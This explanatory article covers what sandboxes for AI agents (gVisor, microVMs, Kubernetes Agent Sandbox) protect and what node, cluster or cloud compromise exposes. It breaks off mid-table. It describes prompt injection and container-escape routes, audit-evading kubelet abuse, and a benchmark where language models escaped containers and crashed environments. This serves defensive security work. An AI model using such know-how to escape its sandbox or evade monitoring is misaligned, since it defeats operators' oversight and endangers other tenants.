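# What an AI agent's sandbox protects when the cluster, cloud or identity system around it is breached

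## What is a sandboxed agent runtime, and what surrounds it?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and chooses a tool, such as a web search, a file edit or a shell command. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the model judges that the goal is met. A coding agent often runs code that the model has just written and nobody has read. The *agent runtime* is the environment in which that code, the agent's tools and its working files run. The *sandbox* is the enforced boundary that limits what code in the runtime can read, change or contact.

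Operators need the boundary because they cannot guarantee what the agent will do. Every tool result enters the model's context, so a sentence planted in a log line or a bug report can redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that every safeguard should therefore hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

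A sandbox built on that principle protects the infrastructure from the workload, but not the reverse. Kaiser, a practitioner quoted in the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine Superuser, says the aim is to "protect our precious infrastructure", and the other tenants on it, from a malicious workload. The machines, cluster, cloud account and login system around a sandbox all have administrators, and the sandbox does not protect the agent against an intruder who obtains an administrator's powers.

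### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file, send a packet or start another program, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, which the kernel allows or refuses. The kernel also manages every program's memory, so whoever controls the kernel can normally read what any program on the machine holds in memory, including passwords and keys.

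A container is a set of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a private view of the system, with their own files, process list and network address. The kernel usually also limits their processor time and memory. A container includes an application and its libraries but no kernel. All ordinary containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so the threat model of containerd, a widely used program for running containers, lists the host kernel as the primary security boundary. One exploitable bug in that kernel can let code out of its container, which practitioners call a container escape.

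A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. Docker offers agent sandboxes that each run in a small virtual machine. The agent has full control inside it, including administrator rights, but can access only the parts of the host that the user has shared with it.

gVisor and Kata Containers both confine code more tightly than a plain container does. gVisor handles a container's system calls in a substitute kernel, so the code interacts with less of the real one. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. Rented cloud servers are mostly virtual machines too, so a container in the cloud usually has two hosts, the virtual machine whose kernel it uses and, under that, the cloud company's physical machine with its hypervisor.

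### The cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a *node*. A *pod* is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node, and consists of one or more containers that share a network address and always run together.

The *control plane* determines what runs where and with which permissions. Its central component, the API server, receives requests to create, change or delete anything in the cluster. A database stores the cluster's desired state, a scheduler assigns pods to nodes, and controllers correct differences between the actual and desired states. On each node, a program called the kubelet starts the pods assigned to that node.

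On a managed service, such as Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS or Google's GKE, the cloud company runs the control plane's servers and the customer decides who can make which requests to the API server. Those permissions can cover a single namespace, which is a partition of the cluster, or the whole cluster. A *cluster administrator* is anyone with unrestricted rights over the cluster, including an intruder who has gained them. Admission control also checks the content of each request, so a cluster can reject, for example, any pod that would have access to the node's own files.

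### What Agent Sandbox does, and what it leaves to others

Kubernetes works best for web services that run as many interchangeable copies, but an agent is a single instance that keeps its files between tasks and may sit idle for hours. The Kubernetes project's blog said in March 2026 that operators could approximate this by combining three standard objects for every agent, but that at scale the result is "an operational nightmare". To avoid this, the project's Agent Sandbox adds a new kind of object, the Sandbox, which represents one pod with a stable hostname and, optionally, storage that survives restarts. A controller creates, pauses and resumes the pod, and deletes it on schedule.

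Extensions reduce startup time. An administrator writes a template, and a controller keeps a pool of pods ready. When an agent session starts, the software managing it submits a claim and receives one of these pods. A cold start takes about a second. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, give the vendor's own figure for Google's service, which is that 90% of allocations from the pool finish within 200 milliseconds.

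Kubernetes' *Overview* of the project describes it as an orchestrator that delegates low-level isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The pod's configuration names a runtime, and the software on the node confines the pod. Kubernetes' *Documentation* calls isolation depth "a deployment choice" and lists standard containers among the options. The first sample configuration in the *Overview* names no runtime, so on a cluster with ordinary defaults it produces a standard container labelled "Sandbox".

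An administrator can close that gap with an admission rule. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a ready-made example that rejects any Sandbox whose configuration does not ask for gVisor. The rest of its prohibitions make a fair inventory of what a carelessly configured pod can take from its surroundings:

- the node's network, and through it the cloud metadata server, an internal address from which programs on a node can obtain cloud credentials
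- directories on the node's disk
- a view of the node's other processes
- the token with which a pod identifies itself to the cluster

The policy protects nothing until someone installs it and binds it to the cluster, and the API server then enforces it.

The project is young. Google Open Source's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* announced it in November 2025 as a subproject of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group for application workloads. A maintainer, Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates*, gave the latest version as v0.4.3 on 1 May 2026, and Google made its hosted version generally available later that month. By November 2026, Kubernetes's installation instructions for the project used v1.0.2. The project's own samples still use an interface labelled v1beta1, although a 1.0 release suggests a settled interface and Royal and Hockin had already spoken of "stable APIs" in May. The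 sample in Podala Narasimha's October paper uses the older v1alpha1. Anyone who copies a configuration should check it against the installed release.

Bradstock (2026) reports in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* that gVisor entered the "CNCF Sandbox" in October 2026. This is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's entry stage for projects and has no bearing on gVisor's isolation. Agent Substrate, a newer Google project, entered with it. Agent Substrate uses its own small control plane to move agents on and off machines that are already running, so an operator who adopts it has one more component to trust.

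### Cloud accounts, roles and tokens

A managed cluster runs in a cloud account, which holds everything the company rents (virtual machines, disks, storage buckets, networks and encryption keys) and the rules about who may use it. A *role* is a named set of permissions in that account. People and programs take on a role temporarily and receive credentials that expire. A *cloud administrator* is anyone with unrestricted rights over the account. The *provider operator* is the cloud company's own staff and systems, which run the physical machines, hypervisors and managed control plane servers underneath the account.

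A pod in the cluster often needs something from the account, such as a file in a bucket. Pods used to store a permanent key for this. They now use a *token*, a short statement of who the holder is, which service should accept it and when it expires. The issuer signs the token with a *signing key*, and receivers check the signature. A *workload identity* is an identity that a running program, rather than a person, proves with such a token. Usually, the cluster issues a token to the pod, and the pod presents it to the cloud's token service. A cloud administrator has configured that service to trust the cluster, so it returns temporary credentials for one role. Podala Narasimha lists the products that do this on the three large clouds: EKS Pod Identity and IAM Roles for Service Accounts at Amazon, Entra Workload ID at Microsoft, and Workload Identity Federation for GKE at Google.

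This arrangement leaves no permanent key in the pod for an attacker to steal. It also links the cluster to the cloud account, so an attacker who gets into the cluster can gain rights in the account. SC Media's *kubernetes runtime threats explained* treats abuse of this link as a separate category, alongside container escape and abuse of the API server.

An *identity provider* authenticates people or workloads and issues tokens that other systems accept. With single sign-on, an employee logs in once at the company's identity provider, and the code repository, the cloud console and often the cluster accept that login.

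### The example: a coding agent at work

A company might run a bug-fixing agent in a gVisor pod on its managed Kubernetes cluster. The agent reads a ticket, fetches the code, edits it, runs the tests and proposes a change. The language model runs at a model provider, which the agent calls over the network. An engineer who has logged in through the company's single sign-on reviews each change and approves the merge.

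The agent holds three credentials inside its pod. It can exchange a workload token for a cloud role that can only read one storage bucket. A repository token lets it fetch code and submit changes. A model API key identifies the company to the model provider, which bills the company for each call.

This deployment is reasonable but far from the tightest. The hardened policy described above forbids mounted workload tokens, so it would reject this pod. Anthropic's guidance for deployed agents suggests placing credentials outside the security boundary. Docker's sandboxes do this with a proxy on the host that adds authentication headers to the agent's requests. Such a service is called a *credential broker*. The example agent has none, which makes clear what each kind of breach exposes.

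### Who can attack it, and from where

A *threat model* is a description of what a system should protect, against whom, and what the attacker can already do. The *trusted computing base* is every component that must behave correctly for a given guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that the agent's code cannot read the node's files, the base contains gVisor, the node's kernel, the hypervisor and hardware below, and the control plane that applied gVisor to the pod. If the guarantee is that no outsider can use the agent's repository token, the base also includes the cluster's and the cloud account's administrators, the provider's operators, the code host, and the login system that determines who is an administrator. gVisor still matters to the second guarantee because it stops other code from breaking out onto the node, but it does not restrict administrators.

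Six *attacker positions* describe what an attacker already controls:

1. Code inside the sandbox. The attacker steers the agent through planted text, or has slipped a malicious package into what it installs.
2. The node. The attacker controls the operating system of the machine on which the pod runs, after a container escape or by some other route.
3. The cluster. The attacker has a cluster administrator's rights and can give orders to every node through the control plane.
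4. The customer's cloud account, with a cloud administrator's rights over the machines, disks, roles and buckets in it.
5. The provider's systems, meaning the powers of a provider operator.
6. The identity system. The attacker can obtain tokens in other people's or programs' names, for instance with a stolen signing key.

The numbers imply no order of severity, and one attacker may hold several positions at once.

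Published designs for agent security tend to concentrate on the first position. The five threats in Podala Narasimha's threat model are planted content, a hostile tool server, malicious generated code, a low-privilege insider and model error. The model assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent, but it treats the control plane, the node's kernel, the container runtime, the identity provider and the policy software in between as trusted. That scope is sensible for a paper about containing agents, but the framework's guarantees do not hold against an attacker in the second, third or sixth position. Its list of trusted parts also does not mention the customer's cloud account or the provider's own systems.

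The table shows the layers around the example agent. The last row includes two outside companies because they hold the agent's code and its conversations with the model, although neither is part of the infrastructure the agent runs on.

| Layer | Who administers it | What the example agent takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (gVisor pod) | The company's platform team, which chooses the runtime and writes the pod's configuration | The limits on its code; a place for its files and its three credentials |
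| Node | The platform team, usually with a system image from the cloud provider | Kernel, processor time, memory and local disk |
| Cluster control plane | The provider runs the servers; the company's cluster administrators set the permissions | Its placement on a node, its configuration and its workload token |
| Cloud account | The company's cloud administrators | The role, the storage bucket, the network and the virtual machines under the cluster |
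| Provider's systems | Provider operators | Physical machines, hypervisor, and the service that exchanges its workload token for cloud credentials |
| Company identity provider | The company's identity team, often on an outside vendor's service | The logins of the engineers who approve its merges |
| Code host and model provider | Those companies, with settings that the customer controls | The repository and its token; the model's answers and the API key |

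## What does the sandbox guarantee against the code inside it?

Code in a sandbox can affect the outside only through the interfaces an operator has granted it, as long as the components enforcing the boundary have no exploitable flaws.

The bug-fixing agent's granted interfaces include its working files, its three credentials, and network connections to the code host, the model provider and the cloud's services. An attacker who steers the agent can use all of these without escaping the sandbox. For example, the sandbox does not stop a malicious push if the repository token allows pushes. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, an attacker who can reach a flawed service on the host over the network does not need to escape the sandbox.

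The designs differ in which software must be free of faults for the guarantee to hold. For example, suppose the agent's test runner opens a file called config.yaml in the repository.

### Ordinary containers and kernel filters

When the test runner in an ordinary container opens a file, it makes a system call and the processor switches to the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the path in the container's private view of the file system, checks permissions, opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses for later reads and writes. The trusted computing base is the whole host kernel, the hardware, and the container runtime that set up the private view. An attacker who escapes the container through a kernel bug may gain control of every other container on the node.

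Kernel filters limit which functions code can call. The Linux feature seccomp checks each system call against a set of rules before the kernel carries it out. It can check the call's number and raw arguments but not the file name, which is stored in the program's own memory. Landlock, another Linux feature, acts when the kernel opens the file, so it can restrict a program to particular directories. With both in place, the request for config.yaml still goes to the host kernel, which applies the filters before carrying it out.

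*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) splits enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules that an operator can fix in advance, while the supervisor handles decisions that depend on what a program requests at runtime, such as which address to contact. The supervisor copies the request's arguments, checks them and performs the operation using the copy, so the program cannot swap in a different address after the check. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests, including a read outside the permitted directories and a connection to an unlisted host, and Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten. These tests show that the rules work on an uncompromised kernel, but the paper's threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities.

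gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes code behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters are also hard to tighten around programs that need very broad system calls, such as ioctl, which covers a large range of device functions. A coding agent is an awkward case, since nobody knows beforehand which build tools it will run.

### gVisor

gVisor's substitute kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process on the host that reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and network stack in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the test runner asks for config.yaml, gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own tables.

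If the Sentry needs the file from the host, it requests it from a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privilege. The Gofer opens the file through the host kernel and passes back a file descriptor, which the Sentry can read and write directly. A setting called directfs lets the Sentry open files itself, which gives it more access to the host kernel, so operators should check whether their release uses it. Other requests never reach the host. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own list.

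An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry gains control of a host process with very few privileges. In the usual configuration, that process cannot start programs or open network connections on the host. To take over the node, the attacker also needs a bug in the host kernel that can be reached through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

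Some faults bypass this arrangement. A bug in containerd could start the container without gVisor. Other faults lie in how the kernel responds to the processor. gVisor's documentation cites the POPSS flaw, which an attacker could exploit without making any particular system call. The flaw also affected the Xen hypervisor.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with few parts, so it starts quickly. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for Lambda and Fargate, is a *virtual machine monitor*, a host process that sets up the guest's memory and emulates its few devices. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualisation hardware. Kata Containers is a container runtime that uses a monitor such as QEMU or Firecracker to start a virtual machine for each pod.

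In a Firecracker microVM, the request for config.yaml goes to the guest's own kernel, which finds the file in the guest's file system. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise the guest kernel requests blocks from its virtual disk, the processor passes control to KVM, and Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host. Kata can instead share a host directory with the guest, and the program that serves this directory becomes part of the trusted computing base.

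An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of only the agent's own virtual machine. Exploiting a bug in the virtual machine monitor gives the attacker control of a process on the host, which the operator can also confine. KVM is part of the host kernel, so one bug there may be enough to take over the node. An agent with administrator rights in its virtual machine can access the virtual devices directly, so it can attack the monitor without first exploiting the guest kernel.

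This is why the number of devices matters. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every job its own Firecracker virtual machine, cites Firecracker's small set of devices as a reason for choosing it. According to gVisor's documentation, device code in other hypervisors can be more complex than a simple system call, and operators often leave the monitor unconfined.

All four designs in the table also depend on the hardware, the configuration and whoever administers the host.

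| Design | What handles the file request | Software that must be sound | What one fault can give an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | Host kernel, container runtime | The node |
| seccomp and Landlock | Host kernel, after its filters | Host kernel, plus any supervisor | The node, through fewer kernel functions |
| gVisor | Sentry, with the Gofer and host kernel for host files | Sentry, Gofer, host kernel, container runtime | From the Sentry, a restricted host process |
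| MicroVM | Guest kernel, with the monitor and host kernel for disk blocks | Monitor, KVM, the rest of the host kernel | From the guest kernel, only the virtual machine; from the monitor, a host process; from KVM, the node |

### What gets past every design

Programs on the same processor share its caches and predictors, the circuits that predict what a program will do next so that the processor can work ahead. After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the caches, and another program can sometimes work out secrets from them by timing its own memory accesses. These Spectre-style attacks make no forbidden request that the sandbox could refuse. gVisor relies on the host kernel and the hardware to defend against them.

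Virtual machines have the same problem. VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined L1TF, a processor flaw known since January 2018, with a second weakness that researchers had considered harmless by itself. On Google's cloud, the group's attack revealed which other customers were on the same physical machine and what programs they ran, and it extracted a web server's cryptographic key. *Rain* (2026), the resulting paper, reports that obtaining such a key took 15 hours on average in noisy conditions. In its disclosure report, VUSec judged that customer data on Google's cloud was at direct risk. On Amazon's cloud, the attack weakened security without directly endangering customer data.

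VMScape, another flaw of this family, lets a guest influence the processor's predictions for the monitor on its host. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected, and QEMU as a monitor at particular risk. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, the fix is to clear the predictor before the processor returns from a guest to the monitor. The slowdown is greatest in workloads that make this switch often.

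Isolation within a single process is the most exposed kind. Cloudflare Workers runs JavaScript from thousands of customers in one process and relies on the language runtime to separate them. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) lists Cloudflare's countermeasures. Cloudflare denies programs a precise clock by updating the time only after input or output, and it prevents them from starting a second thread that could serve as a clock. It also restarts the machines daily and has developed a way to spot likely attacks from the processor's performance counters.

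Even code with its own kernel can cause a denial of service, without a leak or an escape, by using up memory, processor time or disk that its neighbours need. gVisor relies on cgroups, the Linux mechanism that caps what a group of processes may consume. Sandlock's supervisor counts memory requests instead, which Wang and Zheng consider sufficient for buggy code but weaker than cgroups against a deliberate attack.

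Misconfiguration can make a well-designed sandbox unsafe. gVisor's trial command, "runsc do", gives the sandboxed program read access to the host's entire file system by default. This is convenient for a quick test but a serious mistake in production, where gVisor should run as a container runtime and expose only the listed paths. Reusing a sandbox is another common error. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can carry planted text or files from one user to the next.

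### What the isolation costs

Recent performance figures are scarce, and most come from people who built or deployed the system they measured. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare AI agents running on Kubernetes, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Model calls in that deployment took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the connection delay was negligible, and file access did not hold the agents up either. A coding agent may slow down more, because compiling and testing can involve thousands of small file operations. The company in the example should time its own test suite under gVisor before assuming that the slowdown is small.

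Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker and with no sandbox, on one workstation with 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long under Docker. Redis, a database, ran as fast under Sandlock as with no sandbox, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. Sandlock is slower when its supervisor has to check every network message, which raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds. Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 milliseconds for gVisor, but they did not benchmark either system.

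Start-up time matters much more for an agent that gets a fresh sandbox for every shell command than for one that keeps a single sandbox for a whole session, particularly if that sandbox comes from a pool of ready pods.

### How well AI agents escape from containers

In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published SandboxEscapeBench in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The benchmark tests whether language models can find and exploit faults in a container boundary. Each of its 18 tasks places a model in a container with a deliberate weakness and asks it to read a file on the machine running the container. That machine is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

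Four tasks concern orchestration (Kubernetes and the software around it), eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the host kernel. The model has a shell and usually administrator rights within the container. The team tells the model to escape but doesn't tell it which weakness they have planted.

The team reports success rates by difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than by layer. Difficulty follows the type of weakness fairly closely. The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 are all configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges. The seven at level 3 are two more configuration mistakes and five known bugs in the runtime or kernel. The five at levels 4 and 5 are known bugs that the team expects a specialist would need between half an hour and two hours to exploit.

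In the first round, each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 (95% confidence interval 26 to 56%) and in none at levels 4 and 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Opus 4.5 must have escaped from the misconfigured containers almost every time to reach 49% overall.

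Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around a dollar, which makes retries cheap. Both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded much sooner when the team told them which weakness to look for, so finding the weakness was a large part of the early work. With more tokens, the hint made little difference to GPT-5 but roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks.

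The scores also reflect a model's willingness to do the task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. It gave up early in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its runs contained messages declining the task, typically until someone confirmed authorisation. An attacker who can get around such refusals might succeed more often with the same model.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first round, reports that no model solved the hardest scenarios. That was out of date within two months. The team tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the environment had stopped responding, which the team attributes to the model's own attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31 of 90 and GPT-5.5 failed 32. The token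 budget was forty times larger than in the first round, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from better models. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, so the results probably understate what later ones can do.

Failed attempts can still cause a denial of service. In the longer runs, the team counted 75 failed attempts that left the environment unresponsive. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on its kernel. On a shared node, such a crash would stop every other pod on the machine.

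The benchmark covers ordinary containers with known, deliberately planted weaknesses and little monitoring. It does not test hypervisor escapes or side channels. Its results show that a capable model can escape a misconfigured or unpatched container, but its success rates do not measure how often agents would escape from a patched, well-configured system. During development, models also found four ways out that the team had not intended, two of which relied on default login credentials for the surrounding virtual machine.

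Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company ran the same scenarios against its own isolation product on Amazon's managed Kubernetes and saw no escapes from a properly configured deployment. Edera has a commercial interest in that result. The scenarios also target weaknesses of ordinary containers, so the test provides little evidence of how well a product like Edera's resists attacks designed for it.

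### A separate kernel for every agent?

Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with container restrictions inside it. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, makes a similar case for developers' own computers. He built a microVM sandbox for Macs and argues that the agent inside can reach only a stripped-down guest kernel and would have to break through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. He adds that Amazon and commercial agent platforms such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox already use microVMs for untrusted code.

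The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build use lighter isolation, without a separate kernel. Wang and Zheng explain that a developer might prefer this because a coding agent can start dozens of short commands a minute, which makes a delay of several hundred milliseconds per command noticeable. The agent also often runs on a machine where the developer cannot freely use administrator rights. Light isolation makes it practical to give each command its own limits, which one virtual machine around the whole agent does not do. For example, a developer can deny network access to steps that read untrusted text and keep that text away from steps that have network access.

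Both sides have a product to promote. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock. They disagree less than their designs suggest. Wang and Zheng accept that a microVM is the right choice for hostile code from several customers. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers, but says that how they compare with kernel-enforced policies, such as macOS's Seatbelt, depends on the threat model and needs a separate study. In his informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Though informal, the survey supports Wang and Zheng's concern with convenience, because a sandbox can't protect people who don't turn it on. Prasakis proposes making microVMs easier to use.

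gVisor falls between the two camps. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks its isolation below Kata's, on the grounds that the host handles some system calls. gVisor's documentation answers that the Sentry never passes an application's call straight through, and that a virtual machine monitor makes host calls on its guest's behalf too. Neither source offers a measurement that would settle the ranking.

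The choice depends mostly on what else the agent could reach through the kernel it shares. A kernel exploit on a developer's laptop exposes that developer's files and keys, but on a shared node it exposes every other pod, and some of those pods may hold far more powerful credentials than the agent does. The case for a second kernel is therefore stronger in a cluster, and SandboxEscapeBench strengthens it further where patches arrive late.

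The example company already has a second kernel in gVisor. Its node is probably also a cloud virtual machine, so an attacker who escaped gVisor would still have to get past the cloud's hypervisor to reach other customers, but not to reach the company's other pods on that node. If the company moved the agent to a microVM, it could still use Sandlock inside it to limit individual commands, as long as the guest ran Linux 6.12 or later.

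## What can an attacker who controls the node or the cluster do to the agent?

gVisor limits what the example agent's code can do to the node, but it does not limit what the node can do to the agent. The node's kernel supplies the pod's memory and processor time, its disk holds the pod's files, and its network stack carries the pod's traffic. An attacker who controls the node can read all of this and change most of it without finding a flaw in gVisor.

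### Why the boundary faces one way

When the agent's code needs memory, gVisor's Sentry gets it from the host kernel, which allocates physical memory and records its location. Whoever controls that kernel can use the record to find and read the agent's memory.

A microVM has the same weakness, because the guest's memory belongs to the virtual machine monitor, which also runs on the host. Moving the agent from gVisor to Kata Containers might make an escape harder, but the host could still read everything. Preventing that requires confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts memory against the host.

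Encrypted connections do not help much here. They stop anyone on the network from reading the prompts the agent sends to the model provider, but the agent encrypts and decrypts the data inside the pod. The pod's memory therefore holds the prompt and the API key in readable form before encryption, and the reply after decryption.

The node also supplies things that programs normally use without checking. It downloads and unpacks the container image, so it determines which compiler and test runner the agent gets. It also provides the clock and delivers the answers when the agent looks up a server's address.

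Gondolin, an open-source tool that runs agent-generated code in a QEMU virtual machine, is an example of how much the host provides. The guest's disk is a layer on top of an image file on the host. When the guest opens a file in a shared folder, a program on the host answers the request, so the host can change both the folder's contents and its behavior. The host also answers the guest's address lookups, by default with invented addresses.

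Gondolin's host process decrypts the guest's web requests, forwards them to the real server over its own connection and returns the responses. The guest accepts this because Gondolin has installed its own certificate authority in the guest. The host can block unapproved destinations and add API keys as it forwards requests, so the real keys never enter the guest. However, an attacker who takes over the host process can read every web request, rewrite every response and take the keys.

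gVisor and Kata do not intercept encrypted traffic in this way. An attacker on the node would first have to tamper with the pod's list of trusted authorities or find the connection's keys in memory, and control of the kernel is enough for either.

### What published threat models exclude

Designers of agent sandboxes generally acknowledge this limit, though some state it more plainly than others. The table compares four designs.

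| Design | What it relies on | What it leaves out or leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gondolin | The host process and its machine, QEMU's isolation, the guest image's supply chain | A malicious host, a malicious user of the same host account, virtual machine escapes, side channels, denial of service |
| Nucleus | Firecracker's isolation, an uncompromised host kernel, sound cryptography | Host kernel compromise, side channels |
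| agentOS | The host application, and the component that enforces limits on guest code | Hardening the host; safe permissions and credentials |
| Podala Narasimha's reference architecture | The control plane, node kernel, container runtime, policy engines, gateway and identity provider | Attacks on model training, harmful answers shown to people, hardening of the service that runs the model |

Gondolin's list is the most explicit. It also warns that anyone else using the same host account can usually access the sandbox's communication sockets and cached files, which matters on a shared development server.

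Coproduct's *Threat Model (25k plan)* for Nucleus lists a pod's inputs, outputs and logs among the assets to protect, but it also lists host kernel compromise as a non-goal. Nucleus therefore protects the pod's data from other agents and from forged requests, but not from whoever controls the host. For example, each virtual machine has its own secret for authenticating requests, but Nucleus stores that secret in the virtual machine's disk image, which the host supplies.

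agentOS is a beta product that runs JavaScript, Python and WebAssembly code. In Rivet's *Security Model*, the security boundary lies between the guest code and the component that enforces its limits. If guest code bypasses a limit, that is a security flaw in agentOS. If the host application hands over a dangerous credential, it is not. Rivet also makes the operator responsible for hardening the machine or container on which the enforcing component runs.

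Podala Narasimha relies on the most components because his architecture covers a whole cluster. He acknowledges that the isolation runtime and the policy engines become part of the trusted computing base, and that a vulnerability in either remains a risk. His emergency procedure for stopping an agent also relies on trusted systems to revoke the agent's identity, scale it to zero and cut off its network. An intruder with cluster administrator rights could use those same systems to reverse these steps.

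These exclusions are reasonable, since software cannot hide its data from the kernel it runs on. But a buyer would be wrong to take "isolated" in a product summary to mean protected from a compromised host.

### What an attacker gets from one node

An attacker with full control of the operating system on the example agent's node can read the memory and files of every agent running there. For the coding agent, that includes its instructions, the ticket, the source code, the model's replies so far and all three credentials.

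The attacker can also use the node's management tools. According to the Kubernetes project, anyone with access to the container runtime's control socket can start new containers and interact with running ones. The kubelet's interface can return a pod's logs and run commands in any container on the node.

Requests sent directly to the kubelet bypass admission control, and the Kubernetes audit log does not record them. The kubelet can also run static pods, which are defined in configuration files on the node's disk. Static pods run even if they fail the cluster's admission rules. They cannot mount Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, but they can mount the node's directories. An attacker could therefore copy the agent's files while the company's audit log looked normal.

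Security monitoring on the node has a similar weakness. Podala Narasimha's design uses Tetragon, a tool that works inside the node's kernel, to kill any sandbox process that tries to open a token file. This helps against the agent's own code, but an attacker who controls the kernel can disable Tetragon or read the token from memory without opening the file.

The node has credentials too. The kubelet has one that identifies the node to the API server, and the node may also have a cloud role and credentials for downloading private images. The kubelet uses its credential to request workload tokens for the pods it runs, so the attacker can request new tokens as well as copy existing ones. Short token lifetimes therefore help only once the attacker has lost access to the node. In the example, the attacker could keep using new tokens to assume the role that reads the storage bucket.

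### What Kubernetes still withholds from the node

An attacker who controls one node does not automatically control the cluster, because two components in the API server limit what a kubelet's credential can do.

According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, the Node authorizer lets a kubelet read only those Secrets, configuration objects and storage volumes related to pods on its own node. It also limits the kubelet to reading its own Node object, which describes the machine to the cluster, and the pods assigned to that node. These last two limits became stable in version 1.34. The attacker on the agent's node can therefore read the agent's Secrets but cannot use the kubelet's credential to fetch the Secrets of the payroll system, which runs on a different node.

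NodeRestriction, one of the API server's admission controllers, limits what a kubelet can change. Kubernetes describes these limits:

- A kubelet can modify only its own Node object and the pods on its node.
- It cannot remove taints, which are marks that keep most pods off a node.
- It cannot give itself labels that administrators reserve for separating workloads.
- With an additional feature enabled, it can request tokens only for services that pods on its node already use, or that an administrator has specifically allowed.

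The limits on taints and labels matter because many companies use them to keep sensitive pods on particular machines. Without NodeRestriction, a compromised node could relabel itself as one of those machines, receive the sensitive pods and read their memory.

Both components recognise a kubelet by its username and group. These limits do not apply if a cluster gives its kubelets another kind of identity or has them all share one. The API server in version 1.36 also does not enable NodeRestriction by default, so the company should check that its installer or cloud provider has turned it on.

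The other pods on the node matter at least as much. *Extended NodeRestrictions for Pods* (2019), a Kubernetes design proposal, considers an attacker with full control of a "low-privilege" node, meaning one with no pods that could easily take over the cluster. If the node does host such a pod, the attacker can steal the pod's token and use it instead of the kubelet's credential, so that neither component's limits apply.

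The proposal also describes two ways an attacker could cause harm from a low-privilege node. The attacker could label a pod so that Kubernetes treats it as part of another service and sends it that service's traffic. The label could also make a controller count the pod among the copies it manages and delete a legitimate one. The proposal's restrictions on such labels were still listed as alpha, an early stage that is off by default, so they may not be in force on a given cluster.

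Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends keeping powerful pods away from untrusted ones. The example company could do this by reserving a group of nodes for agents. But monitoring, storage and networking tools often run a pod on every node, so the company should also check what rights those pods have.

### What an attacker gets from the cluster

An attacker with cluster administrator rights can do all of this on every node, rather than only to the agents running on one. They can also choose where a pod runs, which image it uses and which sandbox, if any, confines it, and they can create a new pod with the agent's identity and storage.

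An attacker may gain control of the node or cluster gradually, starting with a permission that looks modest. Kubernetes permissions combine an action, such as "get" or "create", with a type of object. The table shows what the riskier permissions allow. Most rows follow the Kubernetes project's guidance on access control, but the runtime-class row is based on how Agent Sandbox selects its isolation.

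| Permission | What it gives the holder | Consequence for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
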